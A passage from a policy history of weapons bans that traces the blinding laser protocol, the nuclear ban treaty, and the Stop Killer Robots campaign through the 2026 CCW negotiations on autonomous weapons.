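The timing also helped. Norinco's leaflet convinced officials that the weapons were real, but the US Army had ordered only 20 of its own, for $12 million. The Pentagon cancelled the contract on 12 October, the day before the conference adopted the protocol. The cancellation arguably went further than the protocol required, because the manufacturer had described the system as a device against enemy optics.

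The protocol came into force on 30 July 1998 (*Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force*, Disarmament Diplomacy, 1998). Crootof wrote in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) that no member had ever violated it and that no state had ever used permanently blinding lasers in war. The record before the ban is less clear. British warships carried dazzling lasers in the early 1980s. Ratnasabapathy's *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (1995) described an American soldier in the 1991 Gulf War who saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker through a range-finder and instantly lost his sight. The ICRC considered him one of the first known victims of a blinding laser.

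It is hard to know how much of the later restraint the protocol caused. Crootof points out that armies can often achieve the same purpose with lasers that dazzle temporarily, and Human Rights Watch claims only that stigma "may have contributed". But the United States had about a dozen laser weapon projects and proposals in 1995, so some blinding weapons would probably have reached its troops without the change of policy.

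Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch named the blinding laser protocol as a model just before the campaign against autonomous weapons began in 2013, according to IPS's *Global Campaign to Ban Killer Robots Will Sidestep Landmines*. Crootof thinks it is a poor one. She lists twelve features that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed, and finds that only one, an active civil society, favours a ban on autonomous weapons. Governments knew exactly what they were giving up with blinding lasers, and they had substitutes. Human Rights Watch accepts that autonomous weapons could change warfare far more than blinding lasers would have, but argues that this makes a ban more urgent. This is a good argument for wanting a ban, but the same potential gives armies a stronger reason to refuse.

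### The nuclear ban treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament, while the other members promised never to acquire any. Members try to decide by consensus at the treaty's review conferences, so the majority without nuclear weapons could not force the five to move faster.

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), launched in Austria in 2007, tried to shift the debate about nuclear weapons from strategy to the injuries they cause. According to Docherty and colleagues, its director, Beatrice Fihn, complained that governments treated the weapons as "a theoretical exercise" exempt from the rules for other arms. ICAN publicised the scientific evidence of what a nuclear explosion does to people, and built a coalition of NGOs, academics, retired statesmen and governments without nuclear weapons.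 Norway hosted the first intergovernmental conference on these effects in 2013, and Mexico and Austria held two more in 2014. More than 100 states then endorsed a pledge to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" nuclear weapons.

In December 2016 the UN General Assembly, where the nuclear-armed states had no veto, voted to open negotiations on a ban on nuclear weapons. Those states boycotted the talks. On 7 July 2017 the negotiating conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to attend, voted against. In 2022 Human Rights Watch suggested the same route for autonomous weapons (Common Dreams, 2022).

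The campaigners had lost some old allies by then. Canada and Norway had led the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, but both belong to NATO, whose defence relies on American nuclear weapons, and both voted against opening the talks. Austria, Mexico and South Africa were among the governments that took the lead instead. Sweden, which had first proposed the laser ban, voted for the nuclear treaty in 2017, decided in 2019 not to sign it, and joined NATO in 2024.

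The nuclear-armed states stayed away, so nobody at the talks had an arsenal to protect. The treaty forbids members to develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and it has none of the exceptions that the laser protocol needed to win over its opponents. When its first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, it had 75 members and another 26 signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together they make up just over half the world's countries, but the treaty has not yet led to the destruction of any warheads. South Africa, whose ambassador presided over the conference, had dismantled its own nuclear weapons decades earlier.

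### Effects on governments and investors

The treaty has not visibly changed the behaviour of the states that have nuclear weapons. They still hold more than 12,000 warheads, and the president of the General Assembly told the conference that the number would probably grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, leaving no binding limits on them for the first time since 1972. The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also failed for the third time in a row. ICAN's *TPNW First Review Conference* calls the risk of nuclear use arguably the highest since the Second World War. The war in Ukraine and great-power rivalry probably explain most of this, so it is not evidence that the ban has done harm, but it does suggest that any stigma the ban has created is weak compared with those pressures.

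Fihn argued in 2018 that the nuclear ban treaty could influence others before the nuclear-armed states, including countries that host or rely on another state's nuclear weapons. So far this has not happened in NATO, none of whose members have joined the treaty. Sweden is the clearest example, because it had favoured the ban and then joined NATO.

Fihn, a campaigner for the treaty, also said that it was already leading to stronger demands on banks to stop financing the companies that make the weapons. Such demands are easier to produce than sales of shares, but one sale was consistent with her claim. In January 2018, six months after the treaty's adoption, the Dutch pension fund ABP announced that it would sell its holdings in nuclear weapons manufacturers. Some investors had objected long before the treaty, however, and Norway's state fund began excluding such companies in 2006. The manufacturers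 also depend mainly on government contracts, which a pension fund cannot cancel.

On the day the treaty was adopted, the United States, Britain and France declared that they would never join it. They argued that nuclear deterrence, which discourages an attack by threatening retaliation, had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than seventy years, and that a ban could not eliminate a single weapon if it ignored the reasons countries rely on deterrence. Other critics add that the stigma is one-sided, because campaigners can put pressure on the British or French government much more easily than on the Russian or North Korean one.

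Supporters reply that deterrence is itself the danger. In their closing declaration on 4 December 2026, the members called it a "fallacy" that creates unacceptable risks, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). The conference's president, Xolisa Mabhongo, said it "defies credibility" that states could keep the weapons for ever without using them, on purpose or by accident. His point is that small risks add up. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, to take an invented figure, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63 per cent. This is a strong argument against relying on deterrence permanently, but it does not show that a nuclear-armed state would be safer if it disarmed before its rivals, which is the real disagreement between the two sides.

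The treaty may matter more to people whom the weapons have already harmed. The review conference agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The treaty makes each member responsible for victims on its own territory, and the countries that carried out the tests have not joined. Kazakhstan is a member, so it has a legal duty to care for people harmed by the Soviet Union's nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk.

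## Autonomous weapons: how the campaign was built

The campaign against autonomous weapons began with academics who had played no part in the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Veterans of those two campaigns then built a coalition around the issue, openly saying that they were repeating a method that had worked.

In 2007 Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield University, began calling on states to negotiate a code of conduct for weapons that choose their own targets. Two years later he and three other academics, Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which is unconnected with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019), a study of how campaigners choose their causes, reports that Human Rights Watch and the ICRC turned the issue down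 at first because it sounded like science fiction. In the spring of 2011 no NGO had autonomous weapons on its formal agenda.

Richard Moyes, who had helped plan the campaign against cluster munitions, talked in March 2008 about taking on autonomous weapons next, but he found little support in the organisation he worked for. In 2011 he and Thomas Nash, a former coordinator of the Cluster Munition Coalition, set up their own NGO, Article 36, so they could work on any weapon they chose. On 5 March 2012 it became the first NGO to call publicly for a ban on autonomous weapons.

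Human Rights Watch had been circulating an internal memo on autonomous weapons since October 2011, without much urgency, and started work in earnest soon after Article 36's announcement. On 17 November 2012, representatives of seven NGOs met in New York and agreed to form a coalition. Two days later, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The report called on governments to ban the weapons before anyone built them (Human Rights Watch, 2012).

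The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, held its first conference in London on 22 April 2013, with about 65 campaigners from 30 NGOs. Sharkey told them that his earlier efforts had mostly felt like "shouting down a wind tunnel" (Wareham, 2013, *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*). The campaign launched publicly the next day, when a friendly-looking robot handed out stickers near Parliament.

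### The people from the earlier bans

The coalition's leading figures had run the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions.

| Person | Role in the earlier bans | Role against autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jody Williams | Coordinator of the ICBL | Represented the Nobel Women's Initiative, a founding member |
| Steve Goose | Arms director at Human Rights Watch and chair of the merged landmine and cluster munition coalition | Edited *Losing Humanity* |
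| Mary Wareham | Helped Williams to coordinate the ICBL, then worked on cluster munitions for Oxfam New Zealand | First coordinator of the campaign, for Human Rights Watch |
| Richard Moyes | Worked for two demining and anti-landmine NGOs and helped to plan the cluster munition campaign | Co-founder of Article 36 |
| Thomas Nash | Coordinator of the Cluster Munition Coalition | Co-founder of Article 36 |
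| Laura Boillot | Campaign manager and later director of the Cluster Munition Coalition | Worked for Article 36 and chaired the opening session in London |

They were open about where the method came from. Goose told IPS that he expected the campaign to work "in a similar fashion" to the coalitions against landmines and cluster munitions. In London he told campaigners that they would succeed partly "because we know how to campaign". Williams reminded them that the ICBL had held its own first NGO conference in the same city twenty years earlier, when critics called a landmine ban a "utopian dream". She wanted NGOs to unite against the new weapons "the same way that we did" then, although she expected the work to be harder.

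Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen compared six weapons campaigns launched since 1992 to find out why the same people keep reappearing in them. They mapped the links between member organisations' websites, interviewed campaigners and followed individual careers through public profiles. Much the same organisations sat on each steering committee, including some with little experience of the weapon in question. A few individuals changed employers but stayed at the centre of successive campaigns. All eight groups on the first killer robots steering committee except ICRAC had been closely involved with the landmine campaign or were led by people who had been.

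Their explanation is less flattering than the campaigners' own. People who have spent years learning how to ban a weapon look for another weapon to ban, and organisations that already trust each other can easily form a new coalition. These organisations also compete to be the first to define an issue. On this view, Human Rights Watch was a powerful organisation that did not want Article 36 to define the issue first, more than a gatekeeper that admitted it.

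The overlap between the campaigns is well documented, but the motive is harder to prove. Human Rights Watch staff had been discussing the subject for five months before Article 36's call, and a 50-page legal report takes months to write, though the organization did speed up after the call. Skilled campaigners would also appear in successive campaigns if they chose every target on merit alone. Boillot told the researchers that people naturally recruit colleagues they know to be good at the work.

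The timing also does not fully fit Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen's argument that new campaigns start when an old one ends and frees its staff. In 2012 many of the same groups were already campaigning against nuclear weapons and against the use of explosive weapons in towns. Boillot said that running three campaigns at once had spread money and attention thinly. Wareham said in 2017 that funding was "dropping off".

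### What the campaign copied

The founders settled on their demand before inviting others to join. At the launch, Human Rights Watch (2013) called it a "preemptive and comprehensive ban" on fully autonomous weapons, which governments should adopt through a treaty and national laws. As with landmines, organisations with very different interests could support one short demand. The campaign also took from its predecessors a central steering committee, a network of national campaigns and a plan to recruit a core group of friendly governments.

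The name "killer robots" was meant to get attention, and most participants at the communications workshop in London liked it because it was powerful and confrontational. Participants in another workshop expected it to make people laugh as well as pay attention. According to Wareham, Williams coined the phrase, though Sparrow had already used it as the title of an article in 2007.

The campaigners also followed the landmine case in their choice of arguments. The laws of war require armies to distinguish between soldiers and civilians, and forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* that a machine would be unlikely to make either judgment in most modern battles. It also warned of an "accountability gap", because it would be unclear who was legally responsible for what the machine did. Defenders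 of the weapons reply that prosecutors could still charge the people who launched an attack, for intending a crime or for negligence.

The founders left open which forum should negotiate the treaty. Goose told IPS in April 2013 that it was too early to say, and the London workshop on diplomacy advised against choosing until campaigners had studied the options. Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, raised the subject in a report to the Human Rights Council that summer, and the CCW began discussing it in 2014. The CCW works by consensus, and earlier coalitions had tried it first and then left.

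Blinding lasers were the precedent for acting early. Goose told the conference that armies were spending more and more on autonomy and that a ban would become almost impossible once the weapons were part of their doctrine. He admitted that the lack of finished weapons was also a disadvantage. On 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, the Pentagon issued a directive that Human Rights Watch interpreted as a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons. Goose found the caution encouraging but noted that senior officials could waive the policy and that it might lapse within five to ten years.

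### Meaningful human control

Goose also told the conference that a human must always be "meaningfully involved" in decisions to select a target and fire. The word "meaningfully" matters because a person can be present without deciding anything. One example from Moyes's technical workshop was an operator who presses the fire button whenever a red light comes on. The participants also had difficulty with naval defences that shoot down incoming missiles, because these need very little human involvement but struck them as useful and acceptable.

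Article 36 developed this thought into the principle of meaningful human control, which requires people, not machines, to make the important decisions about using force. Russell (2022), a computer scientist and one of the best-known opponents of the weapons, uses a chess program to explain how control is lost. Its programmers start the program but do not choose its moves, and it soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before. Similarly, an autonomous weapon selects its target using what its camera records after launch, which the operator could not have known when sending it. Control therefore weakens as a weapon searches a wider area for longer, even if a human ordered the mission.

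The principle of meaningful human control let campaigners discuss autonomy without debating whether machines can think. It also let governments agree with them without committing to much. By 2020 most governments at least said they supported the principle, according to Rosert and Sauer, who call the concept crucial but "still quite fuzzy".

### What the scientists added

The landmine campaign had relied on surgeons, deminers and survivors. The campaign against autonomous weapons had no survivors, but it could enlist people who understood the technology. In February 2013 Human Rights Watch emailed Russell to ask for his support, and warned that a robot might mistake children with toy guns for soldiers. He suggested starting with a professional code forbidding computer scientists to design algorithms that can decide to kill people.

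The best-known appeal by scientists came from outside the coalition. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, supports the campaign's aims but is not a member. In July 2015 it published its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* at a major AI conference, and by Russell's count 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people signed it. The letter said little about the laws of war. It warned that if one major power pushed ahead with such weapons, an arms race would be "virtually inevitable". It also warned that because the weapons need no rare materials, they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. The researchers also feared a public backlash against their own field.

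"Autonomous Weapons: An Open Letter from AI & Robotics Researchers" (2015) called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which is narrower than a ban on autonomy in weapons. It excluded cruise missiles and drones whose human pilots choose the targets, and it acknowledged that AI could make battlefields safer for civilians.

Russell worked with film-makers to make *Slaughterbots*, a short film released in 2017 and funded by the institute. In one storyline, the head of an arms company demonstrates a tiny explosive drone that finds and kills specific people. In the other, unknown attackers use such drones against the US Congress and against students in several countries. The film premiered at a CCW meeting and drew millions of viewers online. Russell recalls that many of his AI colleagues mistook the sales pitch for a real one. He also recalls the Russian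 ambassador telling him angrily that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Yet earlier that year a Turkish manufacturer had shown its Kargu drone, an armed quadcopter. Russell believes the Kargu hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020 without human direction.

These methods were new to humanitarian disarmament, but scientists had campaigned against weapons long before the ICBL. In 1966 American biologists and chemists wrote to President Johnson to warn that biological weapons would become cheap and widespread. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, convinced they would make the United States less secure. Russell cites this as his precedent, so he was drawing on a different tradition from Goose and Williams.

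### The dispute over which arguments to use

Those two traditions led to different views of how to persuade governments. Professional campaigners wanted arguments about civilians and the laws of war. Many academics cared at least as much about arms races and wars starting by accident. Kamnerdrat, summarising research by Matthew Bolton and Cayman Mitchell, writes that the campaign's leaders pressed ICRAC's experts to drop their arguments about international security because those arguments stirred less emotion. ICRAC's members were used to loose, open debate, and some thought the simplified message weakened the case.

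The leaders cannot have rejected the security argument entirely, since Goose spoke in London of the "horrible specter of a robotic arms race" and Human Rights Watch mentioned the danger at the launch. The dispute was probably about emphasis. Wareham told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, "We don't do arms control," and they suggest that a ban on humanitarian grounds also suited the professionals' skills, whereas regulating degrees of autonomy would have required ICRAC's technical knowledge.

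Russell now thinks the focus on accidental civilian deaths was a strategic mistake. It let American and British diplomats answer that better software would reduce such accidents. He replies that they assume armies would use autonomous weapons the way they use drones today. If more groups used them, more often and in less clear-cut situations, civilian deaths could rise even with more accurate weapons.

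Russell's own argument is that autonomous weapons would be a cheap weapon of mass destruction. A drone smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person with three grams of explosive, and a shipping container might hold a million of them. A small group could launch them all at once because no drone needs its own operator. Russell presented this case to the CCW in 2015, hoping to appeal to national self-interest. He was popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela but not with the Americans and the British. He suspects that those two governments cared more about staying ahead of rivals who would also develop the weapons.

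The two groups also disagreed about how soon the danger would arrive. Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel laureates spoke of 20 to 30 years, while Russell's robotics colleagues said "18 months, tops". The longer estimate made the campaign look speculative and gave reluctant governments a reason to wait.

In late 2019 the physicist Max Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of a ban to his house in Boston to look for a compromise. They discussed banning only autonomous weapons below a minimum size and explosive charge, which would rule out swarms of small drones aimed at people but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. The precedent was an 1868 declaration that banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Russell thinks such a rule would be better than nothing, but he fears it would lead governments to accept the principle that machines may decide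 whom to kill.

### Rosert and Sauer's critique

Rosert and Sauer question whether a method designed for landmines suits autonomous weapons. Sauer belongs to ICRAC, so the criticism comes partly from inside the campaign.

They argue, first, that autonomy is a function and not a type of weapon. A landmine is an object that a treaty can define and an army can destroy, but manufacturers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, in different degrees, and a crew can use it for one task in a mission and switch it off for the next. A drone that chooses its own targets may look exactly like one with a pilot. To stigmatize autonomous weapons, campaigners need a sharp line between acceptable and disgraceful weapons, and these features make that line hard to draw. They also help opponents who say that nobody could verify a ban if armies can change the software at the last minute.

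The campaign also lacked victims. Landmine survivors could show their injuries, and opponents of blinding lasers could appeal to the fear of blindness. Autonomous weapons cause no typical wound, because they can kill with ordinary bullets or explosives. This problem may persist after the weapons are no longer new, since wounds don't show whether a person or a program chose the target.

Rosert and Sauer's third objection is legal. A mine can never tell a soldier from a child, but software might learn to, and they think autonomous weapons could eventually comply with the laws of war as well as remotely operated ones, or better. The ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger, had said in 2011 that such systems might cause fewer civilian casualties. Campaigners had already discussed this in London, where participants in one workshop relied on the precautionary principle, which meant that governments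 should not wait to find out whether the technology improves. That argument supports caution now but weakens as evidence about the weapons accumulates. Autonomous weapons would certainly violate a requirement of meaningful human control, but that requirement was not yet law.

They think the name "killer robots" makes matters worse. It attracts journalists, who illustrate their stories with the Terminator, and this lets opponents dismiss the subject as science fiction.

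Rosert and Sauer make three recommendations. One is to put human dignity at the centre of the case. They argue that a machine that decides to kill someone treats that person as an object. This argument does not depend on how accurate the machine is, but campaigners must explain why a machine's choice is worse than a distant gunner's, since an artillery shell also kills people whom nobody has looked at. The founders saw the appeal of the dignity argument from the start. Goose predicted in 2013 that the moral objection would be "the argument that carries the day", and Asaro's workshop preferred to argue from rights rather than from calculations of casualties.

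They would also replace the call for a ban with a duty to keep meaningful human control, whatever the weapon looks like. Governments would then not have to define which machines are forbidden, but they would have to agree how much control is enough, and a government could claim to meet a vague standard while changing very little. The rule could also lose the moral simplicity of a total ban, which Russell defends. He thinks the bans on chemical and biological weapons have worked partly because they are morally simple.

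Finally, they want campaigners to press for majority voting in the CCW, because they thought it was too early to move the talks elsewhere. In 2020 only 30 CCW members supported a ban, and Canada and Norway were keeping quiet.

### From a ban to prohibitions and rules

The campaign was already moving towards the second of these recommendations. In 2019 it published a paper on the elements of a treaty, including a positive duty to maintain human control. In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General*, sent in response to a 2024 UN resolution, Stop Killer Robots now asks for a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons.

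Human Rights Watch describes two prohibitions, one on systems that by their nature operate without meaningful human control and one on systems that target people. Rules would keep the remaining weapons under human control, so a ship could still use them to defend itself against missiles. In February 2023, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states called for a treaty with the same combination of "prohibitions and regulations", according to Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* (2023).

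The prohibition on targeting people partly answers the objection that autonomy is not a type of weapon, because the prohibition depends on what the sensors look for, not on what the machine is. The Mine Ban Treaty draws a similar line, forbidding mines that a person sets off but not mines designed for vehicles. The prohibition also has a similar gap, since a weapon programmed to recognise tanks also kills their crews. The new demand is harder to turn into a slogan than "ban killer robots".

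### Digital dehumanisation

The campaign has also changed its moral argument. It now objects to digital dehumanisation, which it defines as "a process in which human beings are reduced to data points" that others use to make harmful decisions about them. *Digital Dehumanisation*, a 2021 campaign article by Jones, places autonomous weapons at the far end of a spectrum that also includes facial recognition and predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it. Jones writes that killer robots would process people rather than see them.

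This is close to the dignity argument that Rosert and Sauer recommended, but it covers far more than war. Some founders had wanted a broad scope from the beginning. In 2013 the workshop on law proposed that the campaign include policing, partly because governments might otherwise avoid the rules by denying that an armed conflict existed. Asaro's group thought a machine firing tear gas could violate people's rights even if it killed nobody.

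The wider argument brought in new allies. In November 2021 Amnesty International (2021) and the campaign released an Instagram and Facebook filter that showed users what it might be like to be scanned by a weapon, and presented it as a glimpse of war, policing and border control. Amnesty sits on the campaign's steering committee and was also campaigning against facial recognition by police. Hayley Ramsay-Jones of the Buddhist organisation SGI hosted a video series on digital dehumanisation, whose guests included an analyst from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group.

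The coalition has grown from 160 NGOs in May 2020 to more than 300. Human Rights Watch stopped coordinating it in 2021, but the landmine campaign's networks remain strong. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee*, the committee's members include Mines Action Canada, PAX, a Latin American network represented by the Colombian campaign against mines, and Protection, an organisation based in Egypt and France that joined the ICBL in 1998.

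Digital dehumanisation also lets the campaign point to people whom the technology has already harmed, which Rosert and Sauer said it lacked. The campaign's UN submission cites reports that Israel used AI systems to suggest human targets in Gaza and that officers approved large numbers of them with minimal checks. These systems are not autonomous weapons, because a person approves each strike, but campaigners argue that hurried approval comes close to no human control. They add that AI systems reproduce society's racism, sexism and other prejudices, so people whom police already treat unfairly would suffer most.

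Better technology may weaken this last argument as much as the earlier one about telling soldiers from civilians. The campaign insists that nobody can eliminate bias from such systems, but governments can answer that engineers may reduce it below the level of human soldiers or police officers. By broadening its message, the campaign has also moved away from the single demand that held the landmine coalition together. It now objects to the cameras that police use at home as well as to weapons, and a diplomat can support rules on weapons without wanting to restrict those cameras.

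## Autonomous weapons: thirteen years of negotiation

The CCW's parties agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in November 2013, seven months after the campaign's launch in London. They held informal talks from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which began work in 2017. Despite its name, the group consists largely of diplomats. It is open to all parties and, like the rest of the CCW, decides by consensus. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. No government disputed the first, that the laws of war apply fully to these weapons, so the principles did not require any army to change what it was doing.

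### The expert group

By the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, most parties wanted a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) records that the Non-Aligned Movement, speaking for more than 100 states, called for a binding instrument, and that opponents included Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. The parties could agree only that the group should "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

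In 2022 Russia obstructed the group through procedure alone. In March it refused to adopt the agenda, saying that sanctions imposed after its invasion of Ukraine kept its officials from travelling to Geneva. The group lost two of its five days and spent the other three in closed informal sessions. In July, Russia and India interrupted an NGO that was commenting on the draft report, but the chair let the NGO continue. Most states wanted 20 days of meetings the following year, but Russia and a few others refused.

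Supporters of a treaty also began to meet elsewhere. In February 2023 Latin American and Caribbean states issued their joint call in Costa Rica, and in April Luxembourg convened a conference, as the ICRC noted that year. In October the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked governments to negotiate a treaty by 2026. Austria and 43 co-sponsors then introduced the UN General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, and 164 states voted for it, according to the ICRC. Regional conferences followed in Manila and Freetown, and Austria hosted a larger one in Vienna in 2024. These meetings resembled the early stages of the Ottawa process, except that no host set a date for signing a treaty.

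Later in November 2023 the CCW's parties gave the expert group the stronger task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument", in the words of Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, without prejudging whether the instrument would be binding. The Dutch government's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* notes that this was the group's first three-year mandate, and that the parties hoped the group would finish before the end of 2025. In 2025 Switzerland said that the group's draft already largely fulfilled the mandate and was an appropriate basis for negotiations, but the group continued for the full three years. The CCW's 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Delegates skipped the general debate, presumably to avoid another procedural fight.

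The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, welcomed it as a breakthrough, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). Burkhalter, a journalist at Swissinfo, reported that the parties had agreed on a definition of the weapons and some basic principles. The definition was progress, because Rosert and Sauer had doubted that campaigners could define autonomy clearly. However, governments that accept the definition can still refuse any rules based on it.

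### Counting the supporters

The number of governments that want a treaty appears to have tripled in six years. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer reported that 30 CCW members supported a ban. Human Rights Watch counted more than 70 states in favor of a new treaty in 2022, and midway through the 2026 review conference Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

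Support has certainly widened, but by less than those totals suggest, partly because campaigners changed what they were counting. The 30 states wanted a ban, while the 98 either supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Such an instrument might permit most autonomous weapons under certain conditions. Campaigners had also lowered their demand from a total ban to a mixture of prohibitions and rules, which made it easier for governments to join them. The Non-Aligned Movement had spoken for more than 100 states in 2021, although many of its members would probably not have pressed the point on their own.

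On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The tally was almost the same as in 2023, but the new resolution was more specific. The 2023 resolution, which the United States had voted for, stressed only the urgent need to address concerns about autonomous weapons. However, an "instrument" can be a voluntary declaration, so a government could vote yes in 2026 without promising to support binding rules.

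Public opinion looks even more favourable. Løvold cites a survey by the polling company Dynata and the Future of Life Institute in which 94 per cent of respondents in Britain wanted a treaty to "control" AI weapons. Support was similarly strong in France and Germany, and earlier Ipsos polling found broad opposition to fully autonomous weapons across 28 countries. The institute campaigns for a treaty, and few people would reject the word "control", so 94 per cent probably overstates support for a ban. The British government still declined in October 2026 to join 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, in asking for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Public opinion about mines mattered in France because people were angry enough to trouble ministers, and a survey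 does not measure that.

### What the governments want

The United States prefers voluntary norms. By the same account, it would largely leave each state to impose its own controls under the laws of war, and the Pentagon has set up a working group on autonomous weapons. An army can adopt such controls immediately and revise them as the technology changes, whereas a treaty's definitions may go out of date. But an army can also drop its own controls. Steve Goose had made this point about the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which senior officials could waive.

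Russia argues that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, and has insisted that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. At the July 2022 meeting, its delegates said that such weapons, unlike people, cannot panic, and India and the United States joined them in arguing that the weapons could reduce civilian casualties. Cuba replied that being able to panic may be a good thing in someone deciding whether to shoot.

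Most governments think the existing rules were not designed for automated targeting, but they disagree on how to read them. If the rules require a person to tell civilians from soldiers and weigh the likely harm in each attack, then a weapon that leaves nobody able to do so is already illegal, and a new treaty would only make this explicit. If the rules cover only results, a sufficiently accurate machine is legal and only a new rule could forbid it. Governments that want to keep the weapons therefore gain from a text that only restates existing law, and this became one of the main disputes in November 2026.

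China stands between the two camps. Since 2018 it has said that it would accept a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. It defines the unacceptable kind narrowly, as weapons that, among other features, nobody can switch off and that change their own behaviour by learning. Few weapons that armies want would meet that definition. China was not among the five states that voted against the October resolution.

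Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the strongest demand, proposing 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. The ICRC also wants binding rules. It wants to prohibit weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons designed to target people, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

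### The weapons reach the battlefield

For years governments could postpone a decision by arguing that the weapons did not exist. By August 2026 the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) called them "already a reality". Yet Burkhalter reported that at a press conference that month neither the UN nor the ICRC could confirm that anyone had ever used one. Both can be true because an army can have a weapon that searches for its own targets and still have an operator choose them. Investigators can rarely tell from outside whether the weapon or the operator chose a target.

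War reporting often blurs this distinction. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) begins with the growing use of autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and elsewhere. Its examples include drone strikes in Sudan that reportedly killed at least 19 people, 10 of them children, over one weekend, but nothing in the account indicates that software chose the victims. An Associated Press report carried as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) is more careful. It cites activists who say that armies have in a few instances deployed drones that can strike targets independently, but that there has been no widespread use.

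Now that autonomous weapons have seen even limited use, opponents can no longer dismiss the subject as science fiction, as the Russian ambassador did after seeing *Slaughterbots* in 2017. Campaigners had pointed to blinding lasers as proof that governments can ban a weapon before their armies depend on it, but doing the same for autonomous weapons is becoming harder every year. The US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote in July 2025 that drones had caused most of that year's casualties in Ukraine. Operators steer many of these drones by radio, which an enemy can jam, and one solution is a drone that can finish an attack without its operator. Autonomy therefore solves a practical problem for soldiers in the largest war in Europe, whereas the Pentagon could find no military requirement for deliberate blinding in 1995.

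### The last night in Geneva

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026 with a dispute over observer rights, in which Russia objected to the European Union's right to speak and blocked the agenda (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that delegates never formally adopted the agenda or the rules of procedure and held the whole week's talks informally. He also said that many delegations have come to regard the EU as disruptive and hypocritical, because it speaks strongly about Ukraine and says comparatively little about Gaza.

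The delegates started from a draft by Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the committee on the mandate. He proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, leading to a draft protocol. Most states supported this early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. The talks were closed, so some of his details about who objected are second-hand.

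| Time | Wording under discussion | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or else "consider and formulate", a "protocol", or else an "instrument or instruments" | Delegates had put every operative part in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law | New rules would come only "where appropriate" |
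| Around midnight | A plain "protocol" | Supporters had recovered the CCW's normal form of treaty |
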